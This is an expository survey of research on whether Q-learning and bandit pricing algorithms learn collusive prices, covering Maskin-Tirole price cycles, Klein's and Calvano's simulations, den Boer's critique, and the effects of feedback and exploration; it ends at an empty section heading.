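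In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) call the lopsided outcome pseudo-convergent. They measure it by the Bellman error, the gap between a table entry and the value implied by the profit and the best next entry. At the symmetric solution, this error is zero, so further learning changes nothing. At the lopsided solution, the error stays small but never disappears, and the strategies keep shifting slightly in unpredictable places.

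In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Tesauro and Kephart (2002) studied pairs of Q-learners in three market models. The learners converged in all three, at least at low discount factors, and their strategies shortened or eliminated the price wars that sellers with little or no foresight would have fought. In the market described here, both the discount factor and the starting conditions affected whether the two strategies ended up symmetric or lopsided.

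### Fixed prices and cycles among rational sellers

The pricebots move one at a time, while their rivals' prices stay fixed. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) works out what fully rational sellers would do in such a market. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to produce, and they take turns setting a price that holds for two periods. A seller's strategy may depend only on its rival's current price. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and sellers with equal prices split it.

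In the paper's worked examples, demand is 1 − p and the sellers can charge 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 or 1. Multiplied by 36 to give round numbers, the market's total profits at these prices are 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0. The monopoly price is 1/2, which earns each seller 4.5 per period. Maskin and Tirole find two equilibria in this one market, and in each of them both sellers follow the same strategy:

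| Rival's current price | Reply in the fixed-price equilibrium | Reply in the cycle equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

In the fixed-price equilibrium, both sellers stay at 1/2 because a cut would start a price war. A seller that cuts to 1/3 earns 8 in that period. Its rival then drops to 1/6, and the first seller earns nothing. The first seller can end the war by returning to 1/2, but it earns nothing in that period because its rival is still at 1/6. The rival returns to 1/2 in the fourth period. Over the first three periods, the seller that cut its price earns 8, whereas it would have earned 13.5 by staying at 1/2, or 12.8 with a discount factor of 0.95. Raising the price wouldn't help, since the rival would stay at 1/2 and take every customer.

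In the cycle equilibrium, each seller expects to be undercut whatever it does, so it undercuts first. When the price reaches 0, each seller wants it to go back up but would prefer the other to raise it. The seller that jumps to 5/6 sells nothing until its next turn, while its rival moves to 2/3 and serves the whole market. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller at a price of 0 can expect a total discounted profit of 46.0 if it jumps itself and 52.7 if its rival has just jumped.

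This waiting game explains why the sellers randomise. If one were certain to jump, the other would always wait for it. If neither ever jumped, both would earn nothing, and either could gain by jumping. In the symmetric equilibrium, each seller waits just often enough to leave the other indifferent between waiting and jumping. With a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's formula gives a 26% chance of waiting at each turn. A similar calculation gives a 46% chance of waiting at the bottom of the price war that protects the fixed price.

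Maskin and Tirole prove that if sellers are patient and price steps are small, two sellers at a fixed equilibrium price together earn at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit. In a symmetric price cycle, they together earn at least about half of it.

### Klein's turn-taking learners

Q-learners in this market have to find one of these equilibria by trial and error. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, ran 1,000 simulations of two Q-learners with the same demand and the same seven prices, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each learner's only input is its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells. Each update includes the profit from two periods, because a price stays fixed while the rival takes its turn. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.3. The exploration rate falls from 100% to 0.1% halfway through the 500,000 periods and to 0.0001% by the end.

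Klein then tested whether each learner's final strategy was a best response to its rival's. In 667 of the 1,000 runs, both strategies were best responses, the price was fixed, and profits were above the competitive benchmark. Klein counts these as collusive equilibria. In 241 of them, the sellers charged the monopoly price, and Klein also forced one seller to cut its price. The rival responded with further cuts, prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods, and the seller that cut first lost more than it had gained. Most of the other 333 runs ended in a repeating pattern of gradual price cuts followed by a sharp rise.

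As with the IBM learners, the results depended on how much the learners valued future profits. At low discount factors, Klein's learners consistently reached the competitive outcome of the one-period game. As the discount factor rose, average profits increased but fewer runs ended in equilibrium. When the discount factor was very close to 1, learning broke down.

With 24 intervals instead of six, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. Most ended in cycles, and within each run the same seller always made the jump back to a high price. The other seller waited for that jump, which was a best response, and earned about half the monopoly profit or more. The seller that kept resetting the price earned less and could have improved its strategy.

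These lopsided cycles arise because a Q-learner can't randomise as Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium requires. Once exploration has faded, it always charges the price it rates highest in its current state. Suppose both learners rate waiting at the bottom of the cycle above jumping to a high price. They earn almost nothing there, so the value of waiting falls until one of them rates a jump more highly. From then on its rival earns most by waiting, so it keeps waiting rather than taking a turn at jumping. Kephart and colleagues' lopsided pair divided the roles in the same way. A neural network, like a table, couldn't share the cost of resetting at random if it always gave the same reply to the same price.

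The finer grid also makes undercutting more tempting, because the seller gives up less of the gain by lowering its price. The smallest cut from 1/2 raises its immediate profit by 78% with six intervals and by 99% with 24. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) isolates the effect of step size in a different market, where some customers are loyal and others compare prices. Its two sellers take turns choosing the best reply to each other's strategy. They settled when the price step was 5 or 0.8 and cycled when it was 0.02, so small steps can produce cycles even when sellers don't learn from experience. In Klein's experiment, smaller steps also enlarge the table from 49 cells to 625, and poorer learning may explain some of the missing equilibria.

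### What average prices hide

Klein's benchmark for competition is a price cycle, because Maskin and Tirole's theory rules out very low profits for patient sellers who take turns setting prices. The sellers undercut each other one step at a time until one reaches 0, and the other then raises its price to 2/3. Buyers pay 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 and 0 in successive periods, an average of 0.2, and each seller earns 0.061 per period. A cycle can therefore be the most competitive outcome available, but other cycles can be much more profitable than this one.

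*Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) repeats Klein's experiment with seven prices and sorts the 1,000 runs by their final prices:

| Outcome | Share of runs | Average price buyers pay | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Fixed at 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.33 | 0.110 |
| Fixed at 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.67 | 0.111 |
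| Cycle | 29.5% | 0.30 | 0.094 |

The overall average profit of 0.109 is close to that of a market with the price fixed at 1/3. A reader couldn't tell from this average that a quarter of the runs reached full monopoly and almost a third never had a stable price. Siegieda argues that competition authorities should examine how prices move as well as their average level.

Siegieda also warns that cycles look competitive while the average price stays close to the monopoly level. The two sellers' posted prices in these runs do average about 0.46. But buyers buy from the cheaper seller, and the lower of the two prices averages only 0.302. Buyers in a cycling market therefore pay less on average than in any of the fixed-price groups, although still about 50% more than in Klein's competitive benchmark. An authority that averaged posted prices would greatly overstate the harm to buyers.

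The study then gives the two learners different memories. When one learner also remembers its own last price, only 5.0% of runs cycle and 51.2% reach the monopoly price. In the runs that still cycle, the learner with the longer memory earns 0.132 and its rival 0.059. When one learner has no memory and must charge the same price whatever its rival does, the cycles disappear, but 74.2% of runs end at a price of 1/6. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion and raises prices, but the reported figures support this only for the longer memory. When one learner has no memory, the average price falls from about 0.42 to about 0.23.

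The remaining quarter of the runs with a memoryless rival ended at prices of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, but these outcomes don't fit the economic definition of collusion. A seller that always charges 1/3 can't punish a price cut, so its rival could cut to 1/6 and earn 0.139 per period instead of 0.111. At 1/2 and 2/3, the rival would gain even more from a cut. The learner with a memory had failed to find a profitable cut. Siegieda's test for best responses can't detect this failure because it relies on the learner's own final estimates. Klein's test instead recalculates the values against the rival's actual strategy.

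### Price cycles under fixed and changing strategies

The strategies in the cycles Klein and Siegieda found had stopped changing by the end of the run, so the pattern repeated exactly. Maskin and Tirole's sellers also have fixed strategies, but they randomise at the bottom of the cycle, so some cycles last longer than others.

Prices can also cycle because the strategies themselves are changing. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes this for two Q-learners that have no memory of past prices. Both start at the same high price. One tries a lower price while exploring, earns more and sticks with it. The other loses its customers, so its estimate of the old price's value falls until a different price looks better, and it undercuts in turn. The two keep alternating until one goes so low that even the winner's estimate falls. The orderly undercutting then breaks down, prices rebound,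 and a new round begins. If both rebound to the same high price just as exploration ends, they can get stuck there, since they rarely update their low estimates for the other prices.

One can distinguish the two cases by stopping all learning and letting the sellers continue with their current strategies. Klein's learners would keep cycling, because the cycle is built into their replies. The memoryless learners would stop at once, because each would keep charging its single top-rated price. While learning continues, the two price records could look much the same. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* also points out that a cycle in prices doesn't imply a cycle in the learners' estimates. The estimates can drift while prices cycle, and the drift can eventually end the price cycle.

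All of these Q-learners explore less and less over time. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) calls it an open question whether learners that never stop exploring would also cycle in pricing games, though its analysis suggests that they would. It studies games in which an option becomes worse as more players choose it, like a road that fills with traffic. The paper argues that a designer who chose learning parameters only to maximise its own program's payoff would arrive at a combination poorly suited to cycles. It therefore treats cycles with high average prices as evidence that the designers colluded over the parameters. This cannot be a general rule, because IBM's short-sighted pricebots earned two thirds of a cartel's profit from their cycles, although they had no learning parameters to coordinate and each chose its most profitable price of the moment.

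## Why simulated Q-learners usually stop changing strategy

In the standard pricing experiment, two Q-learners nearly always settle, at least in the sense that their strategies stop changing. No theorem guarantees this, which people often shorten to saying that Q-learners "do not converge". The learners settle largely because the experiment makes them stop exploring. Whether we can learn anything about real sellers from this result therefore depends on whether they could safely stop exploring too.

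### The standard experiment

Calvano and colleagues tested 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of β, which controls how quickly exploration fades in the formula $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$. At the highest β, 2 × 10⁻⁵, random picks alone visit each of the 3,375 cells about four times. They ran 1,000 sessions of the test market for every combination of α and β. In each session, two new learners play until their strategies have stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

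In a 2019 draft, Calvano and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of sessions met this condition. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. They examine one combination in detail, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where random picks visit each cell about 20 times:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share that were Nash equilibria |
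|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices, same for both sellers | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Constant prices, different for each seller | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
| Two-period price cycle | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Longer price cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

Strategies stopped changing in nearly every session, but prices became constant in only 64.3% of them, and the two strategies were best responses to each other in only about half. In most of the other sessions, prices settled into a repeating cycle, usually much shorter than the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's turn-taking market. Calvano and colleagues suggest that in the two-period cycles, sellers may be alternating around a price that isn't among the fifteen they can choose.

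The sellers that missed an equilibrium usually came close. On average, switching to a best response would have raised a seller's discounted profit by only 0.2%. Across all 225 states, the average loss was 1.8%, and the learners very rarely had a best response in every state.

High profits also survived many changes to the market:

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
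| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller that enters and leaves at random | 0.58 |
| Random demand, smaller swings | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger swings | 0.70 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

Some of these declines reflect poorer learning. Adding a third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, so the same number of random picks covers each cell far less often. When Calvano and colleagues made exploration fade more slowly to compensate, the profit gain with three sellers rose to about 0.75.

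### How fading exploration fixes a strategy

A seller's strategy changes when another entry in a row of its table overtakes the top-rated one. The seller's random picks can cause this by raising the entry for a price that was rated too low. So can a change in the rival's behaviour that makes the top-rated price less profitable. Both causes become rare as the sellers explore less.

At the midpoint of the settings, with α = 0.125 and β = 10⁻⁵, the learners took 850,000 periods on average to converge. Under the formula, each seller still picks at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods. The paper's figure of 14% is the chance that both sellers do so in the same period. By period 850,000, each seller's rate has fallen to 0.02%. If a session ends then, each seller has made only about 35 random picks during the 100,000 periods that the stopping rule covers, and would make about 20 more if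 the session went on forever.

Meeting the stopping rule is therefore little evidence of whether a strategy would survive further experiments, because by then the sellers have almost stopped experimenting. But the strategies aren't arbitrary. Each seller had made nearly 100,000 random picks by then, and the small losses in the separate test for best responses show that the sellers had learned a good deal from them.

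Running 850,000 periods would take about 97 years at one price an hour, 1.6 years at one a minute, and about ten days at one a second. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can happen within days or even hours in financial markets, although their model of demand would need changing to fit such markets.

### The forced price cut

A high profit gain doesn't show why the sellers keep their prices high. They might have learned that a price cut lowers their later profits, or they might not have learned that a cut would be profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had converged, forced one seller to cut its price for one period, and then let both sellers return to their learned strategies.

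Suppose both sellers have settled at 1.78. By the demand formula, a cut to 1.62 raises a seller's profit from 0.322 to 0.354 for one period. In the simulations, the rival then lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the seller that cut first lowered its price further. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.252, so in a single period at that price the first seller loses more than twice what it gained. Prices then climbed back, and in most cases the punishment was over after five to seven periods.

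More than 95% of forced cuts to the most profitable one-period price were unprofitable overall. A typical cut from 1.78 lowered the seller's total discounted profit by 3–4%. After small cuts, both sellers' prices fell below the forced price before recovering, which Calvano and colleagues regard as hard to explain unless the response is a punishment. If prices were simply drifting back to their resting point, we would not expect them to move further away first. Across settings, the harshness of the response had a correlation of 0.76 with profits.

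Further evidence comes from markets where punishment can't work. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, slightly above the 0.12 that rounding up to the next available price would produce. Learners with no memory of past prices also ended close to the competitive price. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) repeated this comparison for identical products that cost 1 to make and that buyers would purchase at any price below 2. Memoryless learners nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while patient learners with a memory earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. These learners explored by picking prices at random, and other ways of exploring can leave even memoryless learners at high prices.

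The sellers also cut their prices when a rival raises its price, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Some textbook punishment strategies do the same, so this doesn't rule out collusion. But the paper describes it as puzzling that Q-learners would acquire this response by trial and error.

### Three equilibria with two prices

Den Boer and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these learners systematically collude. They allow only two prices in the market, the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. A strategy then specifies a reply to each of four situations, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs, few enough to check them all. With fifteen prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.

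They find three possible equilibria, and in each one both sellers follow the same strategy:

- **All-defect:** always charge the low price.
- **Grim trigger:** charge the high price only if both sellers did so last period. After a single low price, both sellers stay at the low price.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift:** charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they didn't.

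Under win-stay-lose-shift, after one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. The seller that cuts gains 0.030 immediately and loses 0.115 in the next period. Without exploration, a cut is therefore unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.27.

Exploration weakens this deterrent. A rival that often picks its price at random disrupts the high price whatever the seller does, so the seller has less to lose from a cut. Cutting also gains more on average, because the rival charges the low price more often, and the low price then earns the seller 0.105 more than the high price, compared with 0.030 more when the rival's price is high. With a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium only when the exploration rate is below 0.515, and win-stay-lose-shift only when it is below 0.292. All-defect is an equilibrium at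 every exploration rate.

Den Boer and colleagues then simulated 1,000 pairs of learners with β = 10⁻⁴. At this β, exploration falls below the two thresholds at periods 6,633 and 12,308. The share of pairs playing grim trigger started to rise only after the first of these periods, and the share playing win-stay-lose-shift only after the second. In the end, 41% of pairs reached win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% grim trigger and 3.6% all-defect. About 53% reached no equilibrium.

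Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time. The two collusive equilibria can account for at most 43 percentage points of that, so at least 32 points came from pairs that weren't in equilibrium. This test of equilibrium is stricter than the one behind Calvano and colleagues' figure of 50.5% because it requires a best response in every situation, so some of the 53% might pass the looser test.

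The thresholds of 0.515 and 0.292 apply only to the two-price market, but den Boer and colleagues prove a related result for any number of prices. If the exploration rate is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to ignore past prices and always charge the best price against a rival that picks prices at random, which is 1.583 with fifteen prices. Collusive strategies can therefore become stable only once exploration has fallen far enough.

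### Why many pairs miss the collusive equilibrium

Collusion becomes possible below the threshold, but the sellers still have to learn it. Most pairs are playing all-defect when win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. To switch to win-stay-lose-shift, each seller has to learn that the high price is the better choice after both have charged it. Sellers playing all-defect both charge the high price only when they both pick it at random. The chance of this is 2.1% in period 12,308 and 0.008% in period 40,000.

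The sellers also have to switch to the high price at nearly the same time. A seller that switches alone earns just 0.1180, so its estimate for that price falls and it may switch back. As exploration fades, the sellers get fewer chances to try again, and many pairs keep their current strategies.

This timing problem disappears in the case that Bertrand and colleagues analyse, because both players use the same table and always switch together. The players start with the all-defect strategy and optimistic values in some cells. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better. They then alternate between the two actions, which lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that estimate falls far enough, they keep cooperating, and their strategy is now win-stay-lose-shift. The proof also covers a small exploration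 rate that never fades, so permanent exploration doesn't always prevent collusion. Independent sellers, however, would have to make both switches without a shared table to synchronise them.

Den Boer and colleagues looked for a schedule that would make separate learners collude quickly. Changing the speed at which exploration fades involves a trade-off:

| β | Period from which win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium | Share of pairs that end in a collusive equilibrium |
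|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 16% |
| 10⁻² | 123 | 1% |

They also started the exploration rate at 0.292, so that win-stay-lose-shift was an equilibrium almost from the start. Learning was still slow, and only about 36% of pairs reached that strategy. Finally, they fixed the exploration rate at 0.1 for the whole run. This rate is well below both thresholds, but they report that it can lead to substantially less collusion than one that fades to zero.

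### Whether the price response proves punishment

Den Boer and colleagues also use the two-price market to challenge the forced-price-cut test. Suppose both sellers start at the high price, and each charges the low price only in the period after seller 1 undercuts seller 2. If the experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. Seller 1 loses money overall, so the episode looks like a cut followed by punishment.

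Yet these strategies aren't an equilibrium. Seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. Prices stay high only because seller 2 hasn't learned that undercutting is more profitable.

The example proves that the pattern can arise without a collusive equilibrium, but this kind of pair can't explain most of Calvano and colleagues' results. A cut forced on seller 2 instead would have gone unpunished and made a profit. The two sellers in their market are interchangeable, so forced cuts would be profitable in about half of all such pairs. Fewer than 5% of forced cuts were profitable, so these pairs can make up no more than about a tenth of the sessions. Other flawed strategies could still pass the test, such as those that deter a brief cut but not a permanent one. Den Boer and colleagues recommend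 also testing permanent price changes, and counting how many sessions show the full pattern instead of relying on averages.

The best-response test gives evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the price pattern. In the 50.5% of sessions that were Nash equilibria, the average profit gain was 0.854, far above what rounding could produce. If a rival didn't react to price cuts, a seller at such prices could earn more by cutting, and the outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium. About half of the sessions therefore appear to be collusive in the economic sense, a substantial share that still hardly supports the claim that the learners collude systematically.

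### The timescale objection

Collusion that takes hundreds of thousands of periods to learn may be worthless to the seller. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's earnings after period 165 contribute less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. Even when exploration declines at the fastest rate in the experiment, the seller picks its price at random in more than 164 of those 165 periods on average.

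The sellers earn more than the Nash profit in this early phase only because most of the fifteen prices are above the Nash price. Two sellers that always pick at random from these prices earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. If the fifteen prices were spread evenly on both sides of the Nash price, starting just above cost, they would each earn only 0.172. The measured profit gain of 0.70 to 0.90 excludes this phase because it is calculated only from profits after convergence.

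Much of this objection depends on the discount factor, which is implausibly low for a real firm that changes prices often. If a seller set one price an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 would mean it valued profit 14 hours from now only half as much as profit now. With one price a day and an annual interest rate of 3.7%, the discount factor would be about 0.9999, and the seller would care about profits many years away.

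But Q-learning works less well when the discount factor is close to 1. In the two-price market, the share of pairs that reach a collusive equilibrium falls towards zero, even with slower exploration. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the table's entries have to change by too much. Earning the monopoly profit forever is worth 6.75 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 3,375 at 0.9999, and exploration may end before the estimates reach the higher value. Calvano and colleagues also observed that profits eventually fall as the discount factor approaches 1, and called this a known weakness of Q-learning.

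They respond to concerns about speed by arguing that sellers benefit before they converge. As a benchmark, they calculated what the sellers would earn if they charged the Nash price whenever they weren't exploring. The learners soon earned slightly more than this, and the gap then grew. In principle, a firm could therefore gain from partial collusion long before its strategy stopped changing, though the wait would still be much longer than 165 periods.

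Den Boer and colleagues also question why a firm would choose this learner. They matched it against Exp3, a standard learning method with guaranteed limits on regret, which chooses prices at random but favours those that have earned more. They measured profit gain over the whole discounted stream of profits, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When Exp3 replaced one of them, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. A firm that expected its rival to use Q-learning would therefore do better with Exp3.

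The experiment also gives both sellers the same program, settings, available prices and starting time. Filling in the starting table requires knowledge of the profit function, which the sellers supposedly lack. Den Boer and colleagues expect that independently chosen learning rates and exploration schedules would make little difference, but they are less sure about different starting times. *Management Science* published their critique online in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). In the published version, they argue that this much synchronisation suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. They see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out such an agreement or program them to collude.

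### Sellers that have to keep exploring

A simulated seller can stop exploring without much risk because its market never changes. A real seller's customers, costs and competitors do change, and a learner that no longer explores can miss these changes. If customers become willing to pay more, the seller's current price earns a higher profit, so its entry in the table rises and it remains the top-rated price. The seller never finds out that a higher price would earn more. If customers become willing to pay less, the entry falls until another price's entry is higher, and the seller switches to that price based on an outdated estimate.

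Calvano and colleagues did test changing markets, and profits remained high, but the changes followed a fixed pattern. In one test, demand varied randomly around a constant average, so the same strategy stayed suitable throughout. In another, one seller entered and left the market, but the learners could learn a separate strategy for each case because their tables recorded whether that seller was present. Neither test included a lasting change that the sellers hadn't met while exploring. Calvano and colleagues list persistent shocks to one firm's demand or costs among the questions they leave open.

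If both sellers keep exploring, they keep disrupting each other. With fifteen prices and a fixed exploration rate of 10%, at least one seller would depart from its top-rated price every five or six periods on average. Punishments in the standard experiment usually last five to seven periods, so a new disruption would often come before prices had recovered from the last one. At an exploration rate of 1%, disruptions would be about 54 periods apart, which leaves plenty of time for recovery. Continued exploration is therefore a much greater obstacle to collusion at 10% than at 1%.

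Any seller that tests prices, whether or not it stores values in a table, will sometimes undercut its rival without intending to start a price war. The rival sees only the lower price and can't easily tell whether it reflects an experiment, a fall in costs or an attempt to win customers. If the rival punishes every cut, it will start many needless price wars, but if it ignores too many, real undercutting becomes profitable. Learners that generalise from one price to another may need fewer experiments, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

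### Training before deployment

A firm could do most of this exploration in a simulated market and use only the finished strategy with real customers. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms presumably already train their software this way, and that one of their sessions takes a few seconds of computing time. The 97-year figure applies only to a seller that learns from live sales at one price an hour.

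Making the simulation realistic enough is difficult. A program can train at the board game Go by playing against itself because the rules are the same as in a real match. The rules of a pricing game include how customers respond to prices, and den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm can learn this only from actual demand. Their objection is stronger for new products and fast-changing markets, since a firm with a long sales history for a stable product may be able to estimate demand fairly well.

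The simulation also has to include a rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained learners with rivals they hadn't trained against, the average profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The learners then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, even with exploration switched off. Training saved time, but den Boer and colleagues note that the recovery still took far longer than 165 periods.

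Even a well-trained strategy becomes outdated when demand changes. The firm then has to update its simulation, which requires recent sales data at several prices. If its deployed program has been charging the same price, the firm won't have those data until it starts experimenting again.

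## What feedback, exploration and neural networks change

The sellers in the standard experiment learn only from the price they charged, explore by picking prices at random, and store their estimates in a table. Researchers have changed each of these features, often in simpler markets where sellers don't remember past prices and so can't punish a price cut. Prices in these markets can still end up far above the Nash price.

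### Learning from prices a seller didn't charge

A seller that knows its rival's price and the demand formula can calculate the profit it would have made at every other price. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares sellers that do this (full feedback) with sellers that learn only from the profit they made (own-price feedback).

The two sellers offer an identical product that costs 2 to make. Buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 10, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10, and the Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13, just above cost. The sellers ignore future profits and have no memory, so each needs only one profit estimate per price for its 100 possible prices. They always charge the price with the highest estimate. All estimates start between 10 and 20, which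 is more than any price can earn, so sellers lower their estimate of each price they try and then move on to others. This makes them explore without choosing prices at random.

With full feedback, all 100 runs settled at a price of 2.13 within about 105 periods. With own-price feedback, the runs took up to 4,600 periods to settle. Their median price was 8.34, and none settled below 5.06.

Suppose both sellers charge 8.39 and earn 3.19 each. If one seller moved one step down to 8.28, it would win the whole market and earn 6.28. A seller with own-price feedback won't make this cut if its estimate for 8.28 is below 3.19, which can happen if it mostly tried that price while its rival was cheaper. Each failed attempt lowers the estimate by 10%, so an estimate that starts at 15 falls below 3.19 after 15 failures. The seller then stops charging 8.28, so its estimate for that price never recovers.

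A seller with full feedback would revise that estimate towards 6.28 in every period and soon switch. Two such sellers can stay only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of prices where each is the best reply to the other.

Own-price feedback favours high prices because the sellers stay at a shared price only once it earns more than all their other estimates, which fall gradually from above 10. A shared price of 10 earns each seller 4, so it can exceed the other estimates fairly early, while a shared price of 3 earns only 0.5 and cannot hold until the other estimates have fallen below that.

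Asker and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **More sellers:** The share of runs that ended above the Nash price fell from 100% with two sellers to 71.5% with three and 12.1% with five. In a version with differentiated products, it was still 60.6% with six.
- **Random exploration:** The sellers explored for 10,000 periods before settling. Even when 40% of their choices were still random at the end of that phase, the median final price was 4.15.
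- **A little economics:** The sellers assumed only that a higher price never increases sales. A seller that sold nothing at 6 could then infer that it would have sold nothing at 7. Final prices ranged from 2.03 to 3.84, and the sellers settled at least ten times faster.

Even a shopkeeper would make that last inference, so Asker and colleagues expect real pricing software to fall somewhere between their two extremes.

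Full feedback does less to lower prices when sellers remember the last prices and value future profits. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 25 possible prices, the median price was 6.25 with full feedback and 10 with own-price feedback, while the highest Nash price was 2.51. The demand formula shows what a price cut would earn today but not how the rival would respond tomorrow. A seller that expects a bad response never makes the cut, so it never finds out whether that expectation was right. Under own-price feedback, most of the price increase still doesn't require punishment, since sellers that remembered past prices but ignored future profits reached a median of 8.75.

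Sellers also have little reason to adopt the better method, full feedback. In the market without memory, prices average 8.12 if both sellers use own-price feedback and 2.13 if at least one uses full feedback. A seller whose rival uses own-price feedback would therefore lose by switching.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* proves that full feedback leads to the Nash price in a broader class of markets where the cheapest seller wins every customer. It also cites an auction experiment by Decarolis and colleagues in which full feedback made bidders less competitive. The proof doesn't cover that auction because it applies only to games with one equilibrium, and the auction had several.

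### Too little exploration

According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. Sellers would then keep their prices high because they stopped experimenting before they learned that undercutting was profitable. This explanation fits Asker and colleagues' sellers, whose prices fell when they explored more, but not the half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions that passed the best-response test, where undercutting would have lost money.

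The same problem can arise without Q-learning or competition. Chica and colleagues cite Rothschild's 1974 result that a single seller that doesn't know its demand may settle permanently on the wrong price, even if it experiments optimally. This can happen because the seller learns about a price only by charging it.

### Mistakes that two sellers make together

Exploration can also lead two sellers to make the same mistake at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Their learners have no memory and can cycle between cooperation and defection, like the learners in Wunder and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. While both cooperate, they rarely try defecting and are slow to learn its value. Once both defect, they quickly learn how little that earns, and they return to cooperation at about the same time.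 Neither threatens the other or needs to observe it, so a regulator looking for punishments would find none. The cooperation disappears if both explore enough.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* tested this theory in simulations and found that it often failed. The theory assumes that learning steps are infinitely small, which keeps two learners with the same starting values identical forever. With ordinary learning steps, chance differences build up until the pair falls into mutual defection, which is hard to leave. The theory also predicts more cooperation when learners explore less. But when the exploration rate fell from 10% to 0.001%, cooperation became rarer in games where defecting against a cooperator pays at least 25% more than cooperating.

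A firm can choose how much its software explores. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), two owners each choose an exploration rate for a Q-learner without memory. In every equilibrium of that choice, both owners earn more than at the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. In simulations, the owners tend to choose higher rates than would be best for them jointly, because the learner that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable and exploits the slower one. Competition over exploration rates therefore reduces the extra profit but doesn't eliminate it.

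Hansen, Misra and Pai studied sellers that use bandit algorithms, which estimate the average profit from each price and ignore past prices. One such algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for prices it has tried less often, then charges the price with the highest total. It never picks at random, so two identical UCB sellers in a market without random demand run the same experiments in the same periods. Asker and colleagues write that Hansen, Misra and Pai show that experiments can make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, which leads to prices above the competitive level.

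This error can be large in the test market. Suppose a seller experiments by raising its price from 1.473 to 1.925. If its rival stays at 1.473, the seller's market share falls from 47% to 13% and its profit falls by 47%. If the rival also raises its price to 1.925, the seller's share falls only to 36% and its profit rises by 51%. A seller that ignores its rival's price would then conclude that the higher price is much better. It could avoid this mistake by recording the rival's price or by experimenting at random times.

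High prices that arise this way are not sustained by a threat of punishment. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained pairs of UCB sellers that reached high prices together. A rival that played a best response could often exploit these sellers, whereas some trained Q-learners kept cooperating even with such a rival.

### High prices that eventually fail

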